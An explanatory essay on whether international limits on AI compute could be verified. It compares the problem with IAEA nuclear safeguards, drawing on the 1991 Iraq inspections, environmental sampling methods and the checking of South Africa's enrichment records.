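# Why AI compute leaves no lasting physical trace, and what that means for verifying its absence

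## What it takes to certify that something is absent

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Because these chips are physical, scarce and expensive, some researchers have proposed that governments could restrain dangerous AI development by agreeing limits on the chips or on the computations they carry out. Each party would want to check that the others were complying. Arms controllers call this verification, and much of their experience comes from nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, have checked for decades that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

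The material itself makes nuclear inspectors' work easier. Fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, can sustain an explosive chain reaction and is hard to make. Inspectors can check that the amounts going in and out add up, and the plants that process it shed microscopic particles that laboratories can identify decades later. Partly for these reasons, the IAEA could report for 75 countries in 2025 that it had found no sign of hidden nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. Nobody can yet report anything similar about AI chips. Whether anybody ever could depends a good deal on what evidence the chips and their computations leave behind.

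### Correct and complete declarations

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA, and the IAEA checks the declaration. The declaration is correct if everything on it is where the state says it is, in the stated amount and for the stated use. It is complete if the state has left nothing off. According to the IAEA's training slides, a correct declaration provides assurance that nobody has diverted the declared material, and a complete one provides assurance that there is no undeclared material.

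To check correctness, inspectors start from a list of which buildings to visit and how much material each should contain. They count, weigh and measure the material, and between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If something is wrong, the inspectors find a discrepancy with a specific location and size.

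Inspectors checking whether a declaration is complete have no list of undeclared sites to start from. A hidden workshop could be in any warehouse, tunnel or military base in the country, and the government that hid it also wrote the declaration. Inspectors cannot search everywhere, and finding one building empty is weak evidence about the building next door. They need a reason to search a particular place, such as dust on a cloth, a satellite picture, an odd purchase or a tip from an intelligence agency.

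The early record of nuclear inspections shows how much harder this is. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well various nuclear inspection systems had caught violations. Inspections under comprehensive safeguards agreements alone focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, somebody discovered the weapons programme or the state gave it up before it produced a weapon. Iraq came close, and that near miss pushed governments to strengthen the system. Baker finds no known major failure in the stronger version, though a programme that nobody has discovered would not appear in the count.

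### How the IAEA reaches its broader conclusion

The main part of the stronger version is the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information about a state and access to more places in it. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997. The IAEA could already, in principle, check whether a state's declarations were complete under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) acknowledges that its tools for doing so were limited. The agency will consider drawing what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities, only if the state has both agreements in force.

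The finding comes from the state evaluation, a yearly exercise in which analysts combine three streams of information. The state supplies the first, which consists of its accounting reports, descriptions of its facilities and how they operate, and the wider declarations that the Additional Protocol requires. The second comes from the IAEA's own inspections and measurements, including environmental sampling. Inspectors collect dust, soil or water, most often by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth (a swipe sample), and laboratories search the samples for traces of nuclear material. The third consists of open sources, such as news reports and scientific papers, and whatever other governments choose to share.

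Analysts then compare the streams for inconsistencies. Suppose a state declares no work on enriching uranium, but a journal article by its own scientists describes some. The IAEA has to resolve that inconsistency, and every other one it finds, before it can complete the evaluation. It also considers whether the state provided the information it was required to provide and gave inspectors the access it had promised. The IAEA (2014), in a document on its state-level approach, still put accounting for nuclear material, and checking those accounts in the field, at the core of safeguards.

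For each state that passes, the IAEA reports that it found no indication that anyone had diverted declared material, no indication of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in the state as a whole. "On this basis" it concludes that all the nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA is inferring a fact about the whole country from what its search did not find, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the search.

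Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a state has a hidden programme, and let *d* be the probability that a search would find it if it were there. If the search never raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden programme from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 10%, a search that would catch nine programmes in ten lowers the probability to about 1%, while one that would catch only two in ten lowers it to about 8%, which is hardly better than not looking. These numbers are invented, and the IAEA states its findings in words, but the formula shows why a physical trace is so valuable to an inspector. A trace raises *d*, so finding nothing is stronger evidence that there is no programme.

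The IAEA applies the same reasoning to states without an Additional Protocol. It looks for signs of undeclared activity there too, using methods including environmental sampling and satellite imagery. But if it finds none, it draws a conclusion only about declared material, because without the protocol it cannot give "credible assurance" that nothing else exists. Particles can therefore help show that something is absent only if inspectors are allowed close enough to collect them.

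Although well known, the conclusion is also less common than one might expect. The counts for 2023 come from that year's Safeguards Statement, those for 2024 from an IAEA summary, and those for 2025 from *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), a notice in Japanese by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority on the publication of the Safeguards Statement for 2025.

| Year | States with both agreements in force | Broader conclusion drawn | Evaluation still open | Source |
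|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 136 | 74 | 62 | IAEA |
| 2024 | 137 | 75 | 61 | IAEA |
| 2025 | 138 | 75 | 63 | Nuclear Regulation Authority |

Morocco was the addition in 2024, when it received the conclusion for the first time. That year's row falls one short because one state with both agreements received no conclusion of any kind. In all, 15 states received none in 2024, because they still had an outdated protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material. That protocol does not require even an initial report, so the IAEA has no declaration to check. The IAEA has not finished checking the states in the fourth column, and until it has, it vouches only for what they declared. It has not accused them of hiding anything.

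A state can also lose the conclusion. Japan has received it every year since 2003, but Ukraine has lost it. The EU (2026), in a statement to the IAEA's board, regretted that the agency was again unable to draw it for Ukraine, where conditions outside the government's control keep inspectors from some of the declared material. In Iran, which has no Additional Protocol in force, inspectors had the declaration and knew the sites but could not check the material at facilities that military strikes hit in June 2025. The IAEA therefore could draw no conclusion for that year even about this previously declared material, which included highly enriched uranium.

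States that receive the conclusion can benefit from changes in how often and how intensively the IAEA inspects their declared sites, because the agency is more confident that they have nothing hidden. The IAEA calls this arrangement integrated safeguards and applied it in 70 states for all or part of 2023.

### What an agreement on AI would have to find

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used in AI models, which mostly consists of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 is a common yardstick, and analysts often count different chips in "H100-equivalents". One H100 can perform roughly a thousand trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, per second at the numerical precision typical of training. An AI data centre houses thousands of such chips in racks, with power, cooling and fast cables that let the chips work together on one problem.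 The same chips can train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data, or run a finished model to answer users' requests. They can also do other scientific computing.

Baker gives examples of rules an agreement might contain, without endorsing them. Developers might have to stop training a large model once its ability to mount cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. Models for autonomous weapons might need particular kinds of training to make unintended behaviour less likely. Or countries might require an independent safety auditor to approve in advance any training run with certain high-risk features, such as using more than a given amount of computation.

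A rule of the last sort might cap any single training run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An H100 that sustains 40% of its peak speed would need about 2.9 million days to reach that cap. Thirty thousand of them would need a little over three months, and fifteen thousand a little over six. To break the rule secretly, a government would have to obtain a large number of chips, house and power them, and keep them busy for a long time, so inspectors would look for signs of these activities.

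Undeclared compute means chips, or computations on them, that a party should have reported and did not. It would matter to any such agreement because every declared data centre could pass inspection while the forbidden work went on elsewhere. Secret enrichment plants pose the same problem for nuclear safeguards. Even the suspicion of undeclared compute could do damage. Baker argues that weak verification does less to deter cheating and also tempts governments to cheat first, because they expect their rivals to cheat.

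The task consists of stock verification, which means establishing how many chips exist and where they are, and flow verification, which means establishing what computations the chips carried out. A government could fail on either count, by keeping an undeclared warehouse of chips or by running a forbidden job in a data centre that inspectors visit every month.

Baker thinks that, given enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. The preparation includes secure and private ways to check what a chip has been doing, and an inspection system that starts small and can grow. But these checks require inspectors to already have access to the chip. For chips at undeclared sites, Baker relies on accounting instead, and sketches how inspectors might detect attempts to move chips to such sites or operate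 them there.

Diplomacy has not yet addressed questions of this kind. The United States and China held an AI dialogue in September 2026, reportedly their first (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After a summit later that month, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for serious AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly after Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). By the US government's account, they also agreed that humans should always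 take part in military decisions made with AI, though neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The reported terms include no inspections and no ceiling on chips or training runs, so there is nothing to verify for now and still time to work out what verification could rest on.

### The missing counterpart to environmental sampling

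Baker is otherwise optimistic, but lists the lack of an obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling among the major differences between the nuclear and AI cases. If that is right, an AI inspectorate would lack one of the tools that help the IAEA look for what a state has not declared. Baker's claim does not rule out a less obvious marker, or a substitute that engineers could build.

Whether AI compute leaves a lasting trace depends on what counts as a trace. A residue is physical evidence that an activity leaves unintentionally and that remains after the activity ends, such as uranium particles on a wall. An emission, such as heat or power draw, exists only while a facility runs. A photograph of a data centre's warm roof may last for years, but the roof cools once the machines stop. A record is evidence that someone chose or was required to make, such as a serial number, a customs form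 or a log of which programs ran on which chips. A record can last as long as a residue, but the people who keep it may also have something to hide.

The distinction helps show what carries over from nuclear inspection to AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in state evaluation, both for model development and for compute. Krawec rated them on technical difficulty, whether they would need international cooperation, which parties would be willing to use them, and how soon they could start.

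Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, the highest rated is a counterpart of the IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database that automatically collects news, papers and announcements for analysts to review. An AI version could track model releases, patents and hardware shipments, and researchers could set it up without any government's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting in the middle. AI developers already publish documents on their models' capabilities and testing, and might be persuaded to add summaries of the compute they used. Krawec gives the lowest rating to the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a facility. Its AI equivalent would list every chip, server and cooling system in a data centre, which Krawec judges sound in concept but unachievable until some international body has the power to demand it.

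All three use records. The inventory listing is the closest to nuclear accounting and has the same limit: inspectors could use it to check listed data centres but would learn nothing directly from it about unlisted ones. The discussion does not cover environmental sampling. Krawec observes that many IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and gives open-source analysis and voluntary reporting as examples that do not. For future research, Krawec suggests using satellites to estimate a data centre's energy use from its heat, which would add an emission to the records. This pattern fits Baker's claim but does not establish it, because the three worked examples were chosen to show different levels of promise, not to search for residues.

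A more direct approach is to ask what any proposed marker would have to do in order to serve an AI inspector as uranium particles serve a nuclear one. Four tests cover most of it:

1. The marker arises without the cooperation of the party under inspection.
2. It outlasts the activity, so that an inspector who arrives late can still find it.
3. It is specific to the forbidden thing, and lawful activities do not produce it too.
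4. It shows what was done, and not merely that something was.

A particle of highly enriched uranium does well on all four criteria. Enrichment plants shed such particles unintentionally, and the particles can survive for decades. They do not occur in nature, and a laboratory can determine how highly the uranium was enriched from the proportions of its isotopes. But a state may have a permitted use for enriched uranium, so inspectors must compare a particle with what the state declared to judge whether it is incriminating.

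A data centre gives off heat whether or not its operator cooperates, but the heat disappears when the machines stop, and data centres that stream films produce it too. A complete log of computations would last and would show exactly what the chips had done, but only if the operator kept it honestly or could not tamper with it.

For AI, being specific may be the hardest requirement. The same chips, drawing the same electricity, can do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next. An inspector might prove that thirty thousand chips ran at full load for three months and still not know whether they had trained a forbidden model, trained a permitted one, or answered customers' questions.

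## Iraq, 1991: how dust revealed a hidden uranium programme

Inspectors in Iraq faced a version of this problem in May 1991. At Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, they walked through a large bombed building that had a huge electricity supply and no machinery. Iraqi officials said it had been a transformer factory. The wiring showed that someone had planned to run something very large there, but it was weak evidence of what that was. Traces of uranium from Iraqi sites helped show what the electricity had been for.

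### Accounts that balanced

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), these facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors did not normally enter the other buildings, even those next door.

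The first inspection team to arrive after the Gulf War could still account for most of the declared material, including highly enriched reactor fuel that Iraqi staff had moved during the bombing and buried in farmland. Iraq had also cheated at an inspected reactor, where its scientists secretly made plutonium from undeclared fuel. Two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, put the amount at about 3 grams in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), whereas a bomb takes several kilograms.

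The much larger uranium programme used almost none of the declared stock. Iraq had acquired nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium without reporting it, importing some and extracting the rest while making phosphate fertiliser. A material balance, which compares the stock that should be present with what inspectors measure, would have shown nothing missing because this uranium had never been declared.

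Iraq wanted to enrich uranium, which means increasing its proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A nuclear explosion needs at least 20% uranium-235, and an effective weapon needs much more. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses machines called calutrons. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them and uses a magnetic field to bend their path into an arc. The arc's radius is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so it is about 0.6% larger for uranium-238 than for uranium-235. If the radius is one metre, the two beams land about 13 mm apart after half a turn, and separate graphite pockets catch them.

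The United States enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb in calutrons and then abandoned them for more efficient methods. Few experts expected anyone to use them again, which Davis and Kay consider a major intelligence error. When the Gulf War began, eight calutrons were running at Tarmiya in a hall designed for 70. At full size and performance, the plant could have produced 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

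### What the inspectors collected and what it showed

In April 1991, the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms authorised the IAEA to inspect any known or suspected nuclear site in Iraq. By the time the first team arrived in mid-May, Iraqi workers had removed the calutrons and had spread debris from elsewhere over parts of Tuwaitha. They had also taken out the reinforced-concrete floor of one building, and they levelled the rest of it before the second team came in June. The inspectors had few machines to examine and no documents, so they wiped the remaining surfaces and collected soil, plants, water and rubble.

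Donohue and Zeisler, two of the chemists who handled the samples, counted 853 from the eight inspections of 1991 (*Dans les coulisses*, 1992). Of these, 389 were nuclear material, such as uranium compounds, and the other 464 included swipes, vegetation, graphite and steel. The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria coordinated the work, and government laboratories in several countries made the most delicate measurements. These included the isotopic analysis of single microscopic particles, which Donohue and Zeisler singled out as extremely useful.

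The results surprised the analysts, according to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Some of the uranium had isotopic proportions that matched nothing Iraq had declared, and nobody had known that Iraq could enrich uranium at all. Some was also extremely depleted, with very little uranium-235 left. Enrichment always produces depleted waste, but commercial plants stop at about 0.3% uranium-235 because extracting more is not profitable. Only electromagnetic or laser methods separate the isotopes cleanly enough to leave much less. Iraq was unlikely to be ahead of Western laboratories with lasers, so the waste probably came from calutrons, which separate isotopes electromagnetically.

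Other evidence also pointed to the programme, and some of it may have come before the dust. During the first inspection, a defector left Iraq and described a huge electromagnetic project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqi crews digging up and moving large discs, and on 28 June inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying equipment, including what proved to be parts of calutron magnets. By the end of the second inspection, on 3 July, the team had concluded from the buildings and other evidence that Iraq was enriching uranium electromagnetically. Analysis of the Tuwaitha samples was still unfinished then, and demolition had made some results inconclusive, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991).

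The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless credits the samples with a "key part" in demolishing Iraq's cover stories. It is hard to establish how much they contributed before Iraq confessed, but they were harder to explain away than the other evidence. An official could claim that magnets and transformers were meant for another use, but uranium with almost no uranium-235 left in it has been through an enrichment process.

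On 7 July, with the third team in the country and the Security Council threatening further pressure, Iraq gave the inspectors a list of equipment and where to find it. It admitted to electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment and to separating plutonium, and it declared the 400 tonnes of uranium. It did not admit to designing a weapon until October, after inspectors had seized documents in Baghdad.

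The chemists could then check Iraq's declaration. Inspectors brought back pieces of the Tarmiya calutrons, and laboratory staff scraped the graphite with a razor blade, washed the powder in nitric acid and measured the uranium that dissolved. Two fragments from ion sources, where uranium enters the machine, held natural uranium at 0.71% uranium-235. Nine fragments from the collectors ranged from 0.06% to 6.84%. A working calutron should leave this pattern, because natural uranium goes in and the separated isotopes land in the collectors. Iraq had also declared five batches of uranium solution, which its staff had poured into plastic bottles and buried. The laboratory measured between about 0.09% and 5.8% uranium-235 in them, and Donohue and Zeisler judged that the isotopes agreed well with the declaration. The programme had produced far less enriched uranium than a bomb needs. Davis and Kay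 put Tarmiya's declared output at about 600 grams of uranium, at an average of 4%.

Other samples were harder to interpret. Swipes and other material from four places in and around Tuwaitha repeatedly contained uranium enriched to about 93%, which is weapon-grade. It did not match the French reactor fuel that Iraq legitimately held, and Iraq denied ever having owned or made any. The inspectors thought it very unlikely that Iraq's own plants had produced it, and the IAEA's *Rapport sur la septième inspection effectuée en Iraq* (1991) left the question open. The Office of Technology Assessment later described a case of contamination in which a scientist from an American weapons laboratory had apparently carried particles to Iraq and shed them at several sites, where colleagues collected them with the samples. Neither report makes clear whether this accounts for the 93% uranium, but the risk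 of such contamination is why inspectors now put so much effort into keeping their own dust out of samples.

A negative test result could also mislead inspectors. They suspected that some steel pieces came from gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it very fast, but analysis showed that none of the pieces was the special steel used for centrifuge rotors. Yet Davis and Kay report that Iraq had plenty of this steel.

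### From cotton cloth to isotope ratio

The method that inspectors improvised in Iraq is now routine. IAEA staff pack cotton cloths, each 10 cm by 10 cm, in a clean room where filters limit the air to about 100 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic foot. Each kit contains two pairs of gloves, six to ten cloths and bags (Dixit, 2016, *Swipe check*). Staff certify that the cloths are free of uranium and plutonium contamination before an inspector opens the kit.

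At the site, inspectors first wipe their own clothing, so that analysts can recognise any particles they brought with them. They work in pairs, one touching only the used cloths and the other only the equipment. They take several swipe samples from each spot so that different laboratories can measure the same dust, and they seal every cloth in two bags, one inside the other.

Staff at Seibersdorf then relabel the samples to hide their country of origin. They screen each cloth without opening its bag, measuring its gamma rays and the X-rays it emits when irradiated. The screening gives a rough first indication of which radioactive isotopes and how much uranium are present, and whether a sample is too contaminated to bring into the clean laboratory. Analysts in Vienna use the results to assign each sample to at least two laboratories for detailed work (Wagman, *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller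 Than a Pin*, 2022). The IAEA also includes blank cloths and cloths with known contamination, without telling the laboratories, to catch any that find too much or too little.

In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the entire cloth. They add a known number of atoms of a tracer isotope, purify the uranium and plutonium, and heat the result on a metal filament until it gives off ions. A mass spectrometer uses a magnet to sort the ions by mass, much as a calutron does, and counts them. If the chemists added *N* tracer atoms and the instrument counts *R* uranium atoms from the cloth for every tracer atom, the cloth held *R* × *N* uranium atoms. Losses during purification do not affect the result, because they remove the same proportion of tracer atoms and atoms from the cloth. Bulk analysis takes three to four weeks per sample and is the more sensitive way to detect whether uranium or plutonium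 is present.

Measuring the whole cloth at once gives only an average, however. Suppose a cloth carries a thousand particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size at 90% enrichment. The average comes to about 0.8% uranium-235, against 0.7% for natural uranium. An analyst would see that the average was slightly high but could not tell that weapon-grade material was the cause.

Particle analysis solves this by measuring the grains one at a time. Technicians must first find the few relevant grains among millions of specks of ordinary dust. In the fission-track method, they fix particles from the cloth to clear plastic and put the plastic in a nuclear reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 or plutonium atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic around the particle. Because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than uranium-238, a highly enriched grain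 leaves many more tracks than a natural one of the same size. Technicians find the tracks under a microscope, pick out the grain and measure it in a mass spectrometer. The IAEA relies on partner laboratories for this method because it cannot afford to set up its own facility.

The IAEA's own laboratory analyses uranium particles mainly by secondary ion mass spectrometry. The instrument fires a beam of ions at the particles, knocks charged atoms out of them, and forms one image from the uranium-235 and another from the uranium-238. Each bright spot is a particle, and comparing its brightness in the two images gives its enrichment. An automated run can cover several thousand uranium particles, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). Particle analysis usually takes a few days. The IAEA installed a new secondary ion mass spectrometer in 2022.

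Enrichment is only one of the things that the isotopes reveal. Analysts can also learn how somebody enriched the uranium, whether it has been in a reactor, and what the reactor was probably for:

| What analysts measure | What they can infer |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 compared with uranium-238 | The enrichment: about 0.7% in nature, 3–5% in most power-reactor fuel, 20% or more in highly enriched uranium |
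| Uranium-234 compared with uranium-235 | The type of enrichment, since electromagnetic and laser methods separate these two isotopes and the other common methods do not; sometimes also the source of the ore |
| Presence of uranium-236 | The uranium has been in a reactor, because uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting |
| Plutonium-240 compared with plutonium-239 | How long the fuel stayed in the reactor; weapon-grade plutonium comes from short stays and contains little plutonium-240 |
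| Americium-241 compared with plutonium | When somebody last purified the plutonium |

The chemistry of a grain can add to this evidence. Centrifuge and gaseous-diffusion plants use uranium hexafluoride, a gas that reacts with moisture in the air when it leaks and forms solid particles containing fluorine. Natural uranium makes some of the analysis harder because it occurs in soil everywhere. The concrete in one Iraqi building contained almost as much uranium as a usable ore. Analysts can discount this background uranium because its isotopes are in natural proportions.

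These methods let the IAEA detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on a cloth. It collected more than 470 environmental samples in 2021, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80% of them. By that autumn it had collected around 15,000 samples in total, from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*. A few hundred samples a year is a small number for the whole world, so inspectors have to choose carefully where to take them.

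### Why the trace lasts

Plant operators cannot stop the particles from forming. Gas under pressure leaks past valves and seals, and moving or machining a solid creates fine dust. Filters catch most of it but never all. The Office of Technology Assessment describes this as a general rule of industry, but a nuclear plant's dust is unlike that of any other industry. At Tarmiya, the designers had fitted the chemical buildings with massive air filters suited to suppressing such emissions.

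Released particles settle on equipment, walls and window ledges, and people carry them on shoes and clothes into corridors and neighbouring rooms, so an inspector may find them without entering the room where the work took place. Thorough washing is unlikely to remove every grain. Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's sample laboratory, compared a nuclear plant to a kitchen where, however much one cleans, "a speck of material dust always remains".

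A speck of dust is often enough to reveal uranium work. A spherical grain of uranium dioxide one micrometre across, roughly a hundredth of the width of a human hair, contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. Its volume is π/6, or about 0.52, cubic micrometres. At about 11 grams per cubic centimetre, it weighs about 6 picograms (trillionths of a gram). Uranium makes up 88% of that, or about 5 picograms, and one uranium atom weighs about 4 × 10<sup>−22</sup> grams.

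The Office of Technology Assessment put the threshold for the sensitive mass spectrometers of 1995 at about 5 million uranium atoms for detection and 5 billion for a full isotopic analysis. Our grain has more than enough atoms for both. Even if it is natural uranium, it contains about 92 million atoms of uranium-235. An instrument that registered one in a hundred of them would still get about 920,000 counts. The random error is roughly the square root of that number, or about 0.1% of the count, far smaller than the difference between natural uranium and reactor fuel.

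These isotopes barely decay over a few decades. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 704 million years, and plutonium-239 has one of about 24,100 years. Over thirty years, the natural-uranium grain would lose about three of its 92 million uranium-235 atoms, and a sample of plutonium-239 would lose less than one atom in a thousand. Rain, cleaning or demolition may carry a grain away, but if an inspector can still collect it, a laboratory can measure nearly the same enrichment as on the day it escaped.

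Some nuclear residues fade much faster. One of the swipes came from a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous materials, that Iraqi staff had buried in the desert. It carried polonium-210, which can help start the chain reaction in a bomb. Half of any amount of polonium-210 decays in about 138 days, so after ten years fewer than one atom in 80 million would remain. Uranium and plutonium are useful to inspectors partly because the isotopes most important for bombs happen to decay slowly.

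Distance weakens the evidence much more than time does, so wiping surfaces with a cloth works best inside the building. Particles outdoors spread and mix with soil and water, and wind can carry them in any direction. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that inspectors could trace contamination up a river reasonably well, but that monitoring the air over a wide area would require a dense and very expensive network of stations. It also warned that a small, well-filtered plant enriching enough uranium for one or two bombs a year could be quite difficult to detect.

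### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

IAEA staff believed that swipe sampling during routine inspections in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed, but noted that Iraq might have put its secret laboratories elsewhere if it had known inspectors would take swipes. Iraq would then have lost the convenience of shared staff and utilities and the cover of a legitimate research centre, and other methods might have found the new sites more easily. Sampling could therefore make a hidden programme harder to run and conceal even where it failed to detect one.

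In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2, a reform centred on environmental sampling. Inspectors tested the method at enrichment plants, reactors, reprocessing plants and research centres in countries that volunteered. In most cases the samples confirmed what the operators had declared, and analysts could sometimes detect the activity from several kilometres away. The trials also raised objections. An operator who had told neighbours that a plant emitted nothing would not want a laboratory to detect even a harmless few million atoms of plutonium. Companies worried that particles might reveal commercial secrets, such as how they ran an enrichment plant.

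The IAEA decided that its comprehensive safeguards agreements already allowed it to take samples at declared sites, and it began doing so in 1996. This would have helped at the declared buildings in Tuwaitha, but to sample places that inspectors did not routinely visit, the agency needed states to grant it wider access. The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors, in states that accept it, ask to enter the other buildings on a nuclear site and certain places elsewhere in the country, and take swipes there.

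## South Africa and North Korea, 1991 to 1993: checking a declaration against the physics of the material

While inspectors were still working in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea also declared their nuclear material to the IAEA. South Africa signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement in September 1991, and the next month it declared a stock that included hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. North Korea made its first declaration in May 1992 and listed about 100 grams of plutonium. Both countries had made this material in plants that no inspector had visited, so the IAEA had to work out how much the plants had produced and whether the declarations included all of it.

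Iraq's declared accounts had balanced because they left out its secret uranium. In South Africa and North Korea, inspectors could examine the production plants and check whether the declared history was physically possible.

### Material that has to add up

Dissolving, melting or enriching uranium moves its atoms around without creating or destroying any. Only nuclear reactions and radioactive decay do that, and outside a reactor they change a stock of uranium far too slowly to matter. Whatever enters a plant must therefore leave it or still be inside. A material balance compares the two:

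material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships out 480 kg. It should hold 120 kg. If inspectors measure 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes or lost in the waste, or the scales may be slightly wrong. The difference is almost never exactly zero, so inspectors have to judge how large a gap should worry them.

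The IAEA's standard measure is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This differs from a critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

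At a large plant, even good measurements leave many significant quantities in doubt. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1%. The uncertainty in its annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, an inspector who wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm must ignore any difference below about 130 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with about 5% if nothing were missing. The chance of detection would reach 95% only for a theft of about 260 kg.

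Closing the books every month helps somewhat. The plant handles about 670 kg a month, so the monthly error is just under 7 kg. If the errors in different months are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the error for the year falls to about 23 kg, which is still almost three significant quantities. But if an instrument always reads 1% too high, the errors add up to 80 kg again.

Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals alongside the accounts. A seal on a storeroom door works equally well whether the room holds 8 kg or 8 tonnes. Baker notes that inspectors also check the building's layout to help ensure that the cameras cover every exit. The accounts would show a large theft that the cameras missed, and the cameras might catch a theft too small to show up in the accounts.

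Inspectors had no cameras or seals at South Africa's enrichment plants while the plants were enriching uranium, so they had only the accounts, the plants themselves and the uranium to examine.

### Fifteen years of South African records

South Africa announced in 1970 that it could enrich uranium and began building a pilot plant near Pretoria the next year. The plant swirled uranium hexafluoride gas, mixed with hydrogen, through stationary tubes to separate the isotopes. It produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and closed in February 1990. A second, larger plant made only low-enriched fuel for power stations.

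South Africa did not mention in its declaration that much of the highly enriched uranium had come from six dismantled atomic bombs and the finished core of an incomplete seventh. Workers had melted down the metal and returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had made it, less than two weeks before the government signed the safeguards agreement. By weighing the ingots in the vault and measuring their enrichment, the inspectors could establish that the declaration was correct, but not whether there had once been more uranium.

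The IAEA's member states asked its director general to find out. South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant, but the inspectors asked for much more. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they obtained the accounting records of both plants, the history of all imported material, the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980 and the operators' yearly figures for material unaccounted for. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but by luck many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

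The inspectors made random checks across the whole period and looked closely at times when production rose or fell. They compared the feed and product registers with the electricity records, the plant's settings and the number of enrichment stages available. Anyone hiding extra production of bomb material would have had to falsify all of these consistently, month after month. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations recorded by PNNL, a US government laboratory, one inspector recalled that the team had to recreate 15 years of operations with hand calculators. South Africa let them take small samples of the paper, and the FBI and laboratories in other countries confirmed that the ink and paper were the right age. The inspector had never doubted the records, because he thought nobody could fake the personal habits of the people who kept them.

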